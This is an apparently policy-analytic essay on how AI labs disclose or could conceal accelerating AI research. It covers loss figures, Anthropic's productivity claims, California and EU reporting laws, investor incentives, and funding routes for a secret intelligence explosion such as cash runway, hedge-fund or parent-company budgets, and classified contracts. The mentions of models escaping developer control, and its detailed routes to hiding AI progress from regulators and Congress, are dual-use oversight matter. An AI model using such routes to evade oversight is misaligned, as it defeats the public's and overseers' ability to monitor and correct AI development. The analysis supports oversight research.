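Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines to the data for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as labs use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI also included a newer internal model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of the fit.

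This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research was going seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, measured by loss, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The factor of seven is so large partly because pretraining had improved so little before.

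*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) also offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. As a rough calculation, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026 at the fitted rates. Spread evenly, that is about 0.06 a year, or less than three times the old rate. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely right, only that METR should have included it as the default against which to judge others.

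The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had little test text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Two indexes of the models' capabilities show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, so a model that predicts single tokens much better may not gain as much from a long chain of reasoning.

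OpenAI told the public that one part of its research had sped up a great deal, but nobody could work out from the figures how much faster its research was going overall, or how much of the change was due to AI.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

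Faster research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the law, which defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A lab whose research had doubled in speed could therefore truthfully report that it thought the catastrophic risk was low, without mentioning the speedup.

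The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot request them. A lab that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may have more effect through the frameworks, because a lab that includes a limit on research acceleration in its framework has to comply with it and may not mislead the public about whether it has. But the law does not require labs to include such a limit.

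The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring companies to report on research automation. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. When signatories look for risks, the code requires them to consider a model's ability to automate AI research, among other capabilities. They send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model, along with a framework that includes estimates of when their models will reach the next level of risk.

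The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps assess or reduce the risks. The duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research, but the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the lab's products.

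These laws may give officials useful information, but they don't explain why the public learned what it did. Neither requires a lab to publish its rate of progress, and neither required OpenAI to publish its loss record.

### Fast for investors, slow for regulators

Labs have an incentive to impress investors with how fast they are moving and to reassure regulators that they are not moving dangerously fast. Outsiders know this, so they may not believe a lab even when it tells the truth.

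In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. It also reported results from a recurring test in which its models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

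Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." If engineers spend half their time writing code and the code takes an eighth as long, they finish the same work in 56% of the time, which makes them only 1.8 times as fast overall. Their experiments may still have to wait for chips. A lab can therefore produce eight times as much code while its research speeds up only a little.

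The company also asked 130 employees in March how much Mythos Preview increased their output. The Decoder reports that the median answer was fourfold and that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether fourfold is the company's official view and whether it meant the figure literally. A literal reading would mean that Anthropic's AI tools were as valuable to it as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, which the essay considers very unlikely.

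In its risk reports, Anthropic was more cautious about how far AI had come. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its February conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of the tests had become too easy for its models. In August, it concluded that its research had not doubled in speed, but with less confidence than before (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic's policy calls for more precautions if research speed doubles, so the company has some reason to prefer an estimate just below that threshold.

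METR's judgment allows for a research acceleration factor of anywhere from about 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, a lab could emphasize the top to investors and the bottom to regulators and defend both, so Anthropic didn't have to lie to either audience. The wide range also makes it hard to tell whether a lab chose an estimate honestly or because it was convenient.

A lab's announcement that it has sped up its research may be only weak evidence that it has. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has doubled its research speed. A lab that has would announce it 90% of the time, and a lab that hasn't would make a similar announcement 60% of the time because doing so helps with fundraising. Hearing the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate only to 27%. Now suppose an independent evaluator would confirm a real doubling 80% of the time and a false claim of one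 15% of the time. If the evaluator confirms this lab's claim, the estimate should rise to 67%.

For this reason, METR's review was more useful than Anthropic's own figures, even though most of the evidence was missing. METR depends on labs for future access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. But it had criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the company's threshold.

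### What the timing shows

If labs revealed their research speed to attract investors, they should have done so mostly while they were raising money.

| 2026 | What the public learned | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's code output and internal test results | Anthropic had just submitted its draft registration statement |
| August | Anthropic's research was faster, but not twice as fast | The draft was still confidential |
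| 5 November | METR's estimate of about twice as fast | Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading |
| 22 November | OpenAI's loss record | OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion that autumn |
| 4 December | Anthropic's loss record | Two weeks after Anthropic completed its offering |

Most of the disclosures fit the explanation that labs reveal research acceleration because of investors, but this is weak evidence for it. Anthropic was closing a funding round or preparing its offering from May to November, so almost anything it published in those months would have coincided with fundraising.

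Anthropic's loss record is more informative because the company published it after raising its money. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its figures. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that METR's complete report already contained them. If Calvin is right, Anthropic withheld the figures from the public two weeks before selling its shares and published them two weeks after, whereas a company trying to impress investors would have published them before the sale.

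This order may have a reason unrelated to secrecy. Lawyers usually advise a company that is selling shares to avoid publishing anything outside the prospectus that could look like promotion, so Anthropic may have wanted to publish its loss record earlier and waited because of the offering. The argument that labs publish because of investors still fails for OpenAI, which had postponed its own offering and could have shown the same figures to its private investors in confidence. Publishing them also informed its competitors, which Pachocki acknowledged as a disadvantage.

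He gave shared safety measures as the reason for accepting it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Labs can hardly agree on such limits without knowing roughly how far along the others are. Sam Altman also connected the figures to the White House Accord, in which labs agreed to establish safety standards.

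This motive may be selfish, because a lab might propose a limit that holds back its rivals more than itself. For example, a limit on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that labs would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to publish that did not depend on investors.

Pressure from staff and the public probably mattered less for the METR review. METR began work almost four weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his resignation cannot have prompted the review. The review may have put pressure on Anthropic. The day after METR published it, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had not worked on the review or seen the hidden evidence. Four days later, Anthropic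 announced that it had met the threshold.

The company's safety policy is the best explanation for the August report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Such a report could still help Anthropic raise money if investors or business customers prefer a lab that seems honest about its risks. But a report written mainly to impress them would probably not include the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2."

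Comparing labs might also help show whether investors are the reason. Google can fund its AI research from its other businesses, so it has less need to convince outsiders that the research is speeding up. Mowshowitz named Google among the labs that should now publish their loss figures. If Google never does, that would fit the idea that fundraising makes labs more open, although Google might also be less interested in shared limits.

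On the evidence so far, investors probably encouraged Anthropic to advertise that AI was speeding up its work, and the stock offering made it choose its words carefully. Its safety policy and the argument among labs about slowing down had more to do with the actual measurements of its progress than investors did.

The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI showed investors privately would be better evidence. If they contained dated measurements of internal models that the public saw only later, investors got the information first and may be why the labs collected it in that form. If they contained little beyond revenue and forecasts, investors cannot have been pressing very hard for measurements. Such documents sometimes become public in lawsuits, as OpenAI's emails about openness and recruiting did.

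Anthropic's behavior in 2027 will also help show whether investors are the reason for these disclosures, because it has enough cash that it may not need to sell shares for a while. If it keeps publishing its rate of progress during that time, fundraising is unlikely to be the main reason it does so. If it stops and then resumes shortly before its next share sale, investors will look much more important.

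## How a lab could pay for a concealed acceleration

Investors have the most influence over a lab just before they pay it. Anthropic raised enough in 2026 to put off its next share sale for some time, and other labs have owners or backers who don't insist on public results. A lab in either position could hide an acceleration for a while without running out of money, though how long would depend on who funds it.

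### The argument over secret acceleration

Writers on this subject usually discuss an extreme case called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve so quickly that they soon surpass people at almost everything. The essay that listed fundraising among the obstacles to hiding an intelligence explosion also suggests ways around that obstacle. Its author thinks a secret explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

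The author guessed in 2025 that an explosion might cost anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, and took $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. The essay cites two projects as evidence that private investors will pay for something of that size: the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, at $21 billion in today's money, and Gorgon, an Australian gas project, at $54 billion. These are weak precedents for a secret project, since the investors knew what they were paying for. But the size of the sums is no longer an obstacle. The essay's best example from AI was the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025, and by October 2026 Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion.

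A lab could also fund itself by selling older or weaker models, which cost less to run and need less protection. Or it could sell a better model at a high price to a few customers, such as trading firms, or use the model to trade for itself. Trading would attract less attention than a product launch, but it probably couldn't support a frontier lab. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, made about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024. That would have covered about three and a half months of Anthropic's spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

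One reader replied that competition makes a small lead less valuable, because cheap models can do much of the work that expensive ones do. If so, a lab loses few customers by keeping its best model secret, but investors also have less reason to pay for a secret lead that may not earn much. The same reader doubted that progress would be sudden. The author answered that gradual progress inside a lab could still look sudden from outside if the lab kept to its usual release schedule while its research sped up.

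Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who risked his shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company, is more confident that labs will try. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, he defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that the leaders of a project that builds it will keep it secret for some months while they use it to automate their research. He expects them to fear that disclosure could cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or help enemies get the project shut down. He doesn't explain how they would pay for the research, so his prediction assumes that the lab already has enough money or that its funders keep quiet.

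Funders might well keep quiet about a concealed acceleration. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought investors and people in the industry would probably know roughly what was happening, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype for lack of a credible source. If that reader is right, the need to raise money makes a lab inform its investors but does little to inform the public.

### Backers who do not need a product

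Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has come closest to raising money on these terms. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. According to 智东西's Chinese-language report *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (July 2026), it had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products in the near future. LinkedIn listed 33 employees.

IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) reports that investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. 智东西 cites figures from the data company PitchBook that put the total at $7 billion by July 2026. SSI therefore seems to have raised about $4 billion with little publicity.

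On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was also investing in SSI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Neither company published the sum, but several newspapers put it at $5 billion. Nvidia decided to invest after getting a rare look at SSI's research.

Even SSI had to show its work to get its largest reported investment, but it could do so in private, as Yosha's model predicts for a company with something to protect. The earlier investors seem to have relied heavily on Sutskever's reputation. Nvidia may also be easier to satisfy than other investors, because it sells chips to many labs and can profit from SSI's growth even if SSI never has a product.

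SSI is still small. The $7 billion plus Nvidia's reported $5 billion would have covered about nine weeks of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026. Patient backers can support a secretive lab with a few dozen researchers, but nobody has shown that they would do the same for a frontier lab. Their patience may also be limited. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to show its first product.

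### An owner with another business

The Chinese lab DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which uses computer models to choose trades.

DeepSeek shared its work without needing to attract investors, which suggests that investors aren't the main reason labs are open. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, for anyone to download, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer the year before that publishing helped to attract talented people. One example can't settle the question, and DeepSeek could have kept better models to itself, but it gave away far more than most labs that were raising billions.

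A hedge fund can pay for only a limited amount of research. A fund that manages $10 billion, charges 2% a year and keeps a fifth of a 30% annual return would earn $800 million that year. That is plenty for a small lab, but Anthropic spent that much about every four days in the third quarter.

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of the round himself, and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) adds that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was still committed to building AGI. The investors therefore knew his goal, as Anthropic's investors know Anthropic's. It is not public whether they also saw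 measurements of his progress.

DeepSeek then raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information obtained details of the round, and its *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* found that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. On 20 November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that DeepSeek still hadn't announced the details of its latest round. Reporters had found the investors in business registration records, which listed Tencent, CATL and the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

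DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in roughly half a year while telling the public little about who was paying. Rising costs had forced it to find investors, but those investors left Liang in control and did not make him publish much. The registration records did not show how fast its research was going.

### Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and funds it from a much larger business, so Alphabet's accounts can work like a host budget. Alphabet's 2024 annual report puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a category called "Alphabet-level activities," together with philanthropy and some central corporate costs. The category lost about $10.5 billion that year. Shareholders could see the total, but not how much of it DeepMind had spent or on which projects.

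Alphabet spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024. A secret project costing $1 billion a year would have been 2% of that, about the same as the Manhattan Project's share of the War Department's budget. Alphabet has increased its spending since then, so it could now hide a larger project. It would also have less to hide physically, because a project to automate AI research could run in the same data centers as Google's other work, whereas the Army had to build enormous new plants for the bomb.

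Alphabet needs some outside money and sells bonds to help pay for data centers. But its lenders mostly want to know whether it can repay them, and it can reassure them by pointing to Google's advertising business, without mentioning DeepMind's models. Alphabet could also argue more easily than Anthropic that faster AI research was not material to its shareholders, because most of its $350 billion in 2024 revenue came from advertising.

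Google has hidden projects before. Kokotajlo mentions Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, according to The Intercept, which exposed it in August 2018 using information from inside the company. After staff protested against both projects, Google abandoned Dragonfly and let the Maven contract expire. Google had no trouble paying for Dragonfly, but it struggled to hide the project from employees who objected to it. Kokotajlo expects AGI to make such secrecy easier, because a lab could do its research with fewer people.

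### Anthropic's runway

A lab without a rich parent company can fund itself with money it has already raised. Its runway is how long it can keep spending before it needs more. Anthropic is a convenient example because its accounts are public, though there is no sign that it wants to stop talking to investors.

The $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's first filing was probably its cash at the end of June, when the accounts in that filing stopped. Its third-quarter revenue and operating loss add up to costs of about $17.5 billion. With no revenue at all and constant costs, the runway would be

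$131 billion ÷ $17.5 billion per quarter ≈ 7.5 quarters,

or about 22 months. The November share sales brought in roughly $118 billion more. With about $249 billion, Anthropic could last more than three and a half years.

However, Anthropic's costs rose by 66% between the second quarter and the third. Part of that increase may not be repeated. Rijo reports that third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, and $5.0 billion of computing power that Anthropic had rented at short notice for much more than it pays under long contracts. The table therefore also includes a slower rate of cost growth. In the last column, Anthropic keeps earning what it earned in the third quarter by selling its existing models.

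| Growth in costs per quarter | $131 billion, no revenue | $249 billion, no revenue | $249 billion, constant revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 months | 43 months | over a century |
| 30% | 11 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 66% | 8 months | 11 months | 12 months |

The essay on secret intelligence explosions considers one that lasts only a few months, and Kokotajlo also writes about a period of months. Even in the worst case in the table, Anthropic could pay for eight months. A lab that tripled its research speed and hid all of the improvement for that long would build a hidden lead of 16 months of progress at the old pace. It could then return to investors with much better models than they expected, so it would only have to raise enough money beforehand to cover the months of secrecy.

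Anthropic couldn't stay quiet for many years, because its spending commitments of about $895 billion are 3.6 times its cash after the share sales. Most of the commitments fall due over the next two decades, but Ortutay lists $70 billion as due within 12 months, which equals a year of spending at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to pay its staff on top of that, so its costs will probably keep rising.

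The columns without revenue are also unrealistic for a lab with a secret. If Anthropic stopped selling its models, customers would notice the same day and shareholders would see the collapse in revenue in its next quarterly report. A lab hiding an acceleration would have to keep its sales looking normal, which limits how much computing power it could move from customers to its researchers. The researchers would probably need more computing power to test all the ideas their AI systems produced.

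### Money and orders from the government

A government could also pay a lab and keep the payment secret. The contracts made public so far are too small to pay for a concealed acceleration. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $200 million a day.

A whole frontier lab would be hard to hide even in the Pentagon's budget. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic costs $70 billion a year to run, which is 8% of the Pentagon's 2025 budget request and more than three quarters of the amount the request labeled as classified. But a lab that already has chips and customers wouldn't need the government to pay for everything. A classified contract worth $5 billion a year for work on automated research would be only 0.6% of the request, a smaller share than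 the Manhattan Project took in wartime.

Such a contract could also limit what the lab's shareholders learn. SEC rules forbid companies from including classified information in their filings. In matters of national security, the head of a federal agency, acting with the President's authority, can also exempt a company, by written directive, from its usual duty to keep accurate books. The agency must send the two congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary of these directives. A lab could then lawfully leave part of its work out of the reports investors rely on, while a few members of Congress knew that some arrangement existed.

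The government can also order secrecy for research it did not fund. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application if publication might harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. Labs could avoid this law by not applying for patents, but it is a precedent for making privately funded research secret.

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would go much further and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Labs and cloud companies might form a joint venture under something like a defense contract, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought a private company could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a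 powerful weapon.

Aschenbrenner also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government could not hide that much money in another program's budget, though it could still keep the research secret, as it did with nuclear weapons after 1945. By December 2026 Congress had made no such appropriation, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public instead of joining a national project. The dates he predicted have not passed yet, but so far private investors have paid for what he thought the government would have to fund.

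The government has used orders more than money. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that asked labs to let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is formally voluntary, but on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

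The public can't judge how much officials learn from this system, because the administration has refused to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). If access begins only when a lab plans a release, officials may never see a model that the lab keeps for its own research. Even for other models, 30 days is short compared with the three to nine months that Kokotajlo thinks usually pass before the public hears of a new capability. The system could also help a lab hide its progress, because a government delay would give the lab an excellent excuse for not selling its best model.

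### Hidden from the public, known to the White House

Kokotajlo expects a lab with AGI to tell the White House even if its leaders have selfish motives. If they hid the project from the President and an employee revealed it, he might shut it down. If they had already briefed him and asked for help protecting the technology from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The government could then help the lab stop leaks.

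Some employees might still talk, but perhaps not to their own government. One reader of the essay pointed out that the scientists who spied on the Manhattan Project did not want any single country to dominate. They told the Soviet Union because telling Congress would not have prevented such dominance.

Congress could have less oversight of such a lab than of a black program. The Pentagon has to ask Congress for money and notify the defense committees before it starts a new special access program. A lab that spends its own cash and only briefs the White House doesn't need an appropriation, so no committee has to hear about it. Congress could still pass a law or call witnesses, but only if its members suspected something. The lab's investors would also have little influence, because they would have already paid.

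To prevent this, Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly that they will not build AGI in secret. He also proposes reporting rules that would apply no matter who pays for the research. Once a lab's models reached certain benchmark scores, the lab would have to publish its internal models' best results. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally, and let its employees criticize its safety arguments in public without asking permission.

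He used to think that openness would make the race between labs worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to go as fast as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out by spying. A reader objected that American labs probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They could therefore learn a lot from these disclosures, such as which research directions work, and use the news to raise money. This is a serious objection to giving thousands of researchers access to internal models, since some of them might use the models' answers to train other models. The objection is weaker against publishing a few benchmark scores, which would show the public how fast a lab was improving but give competitors little help in catching up.
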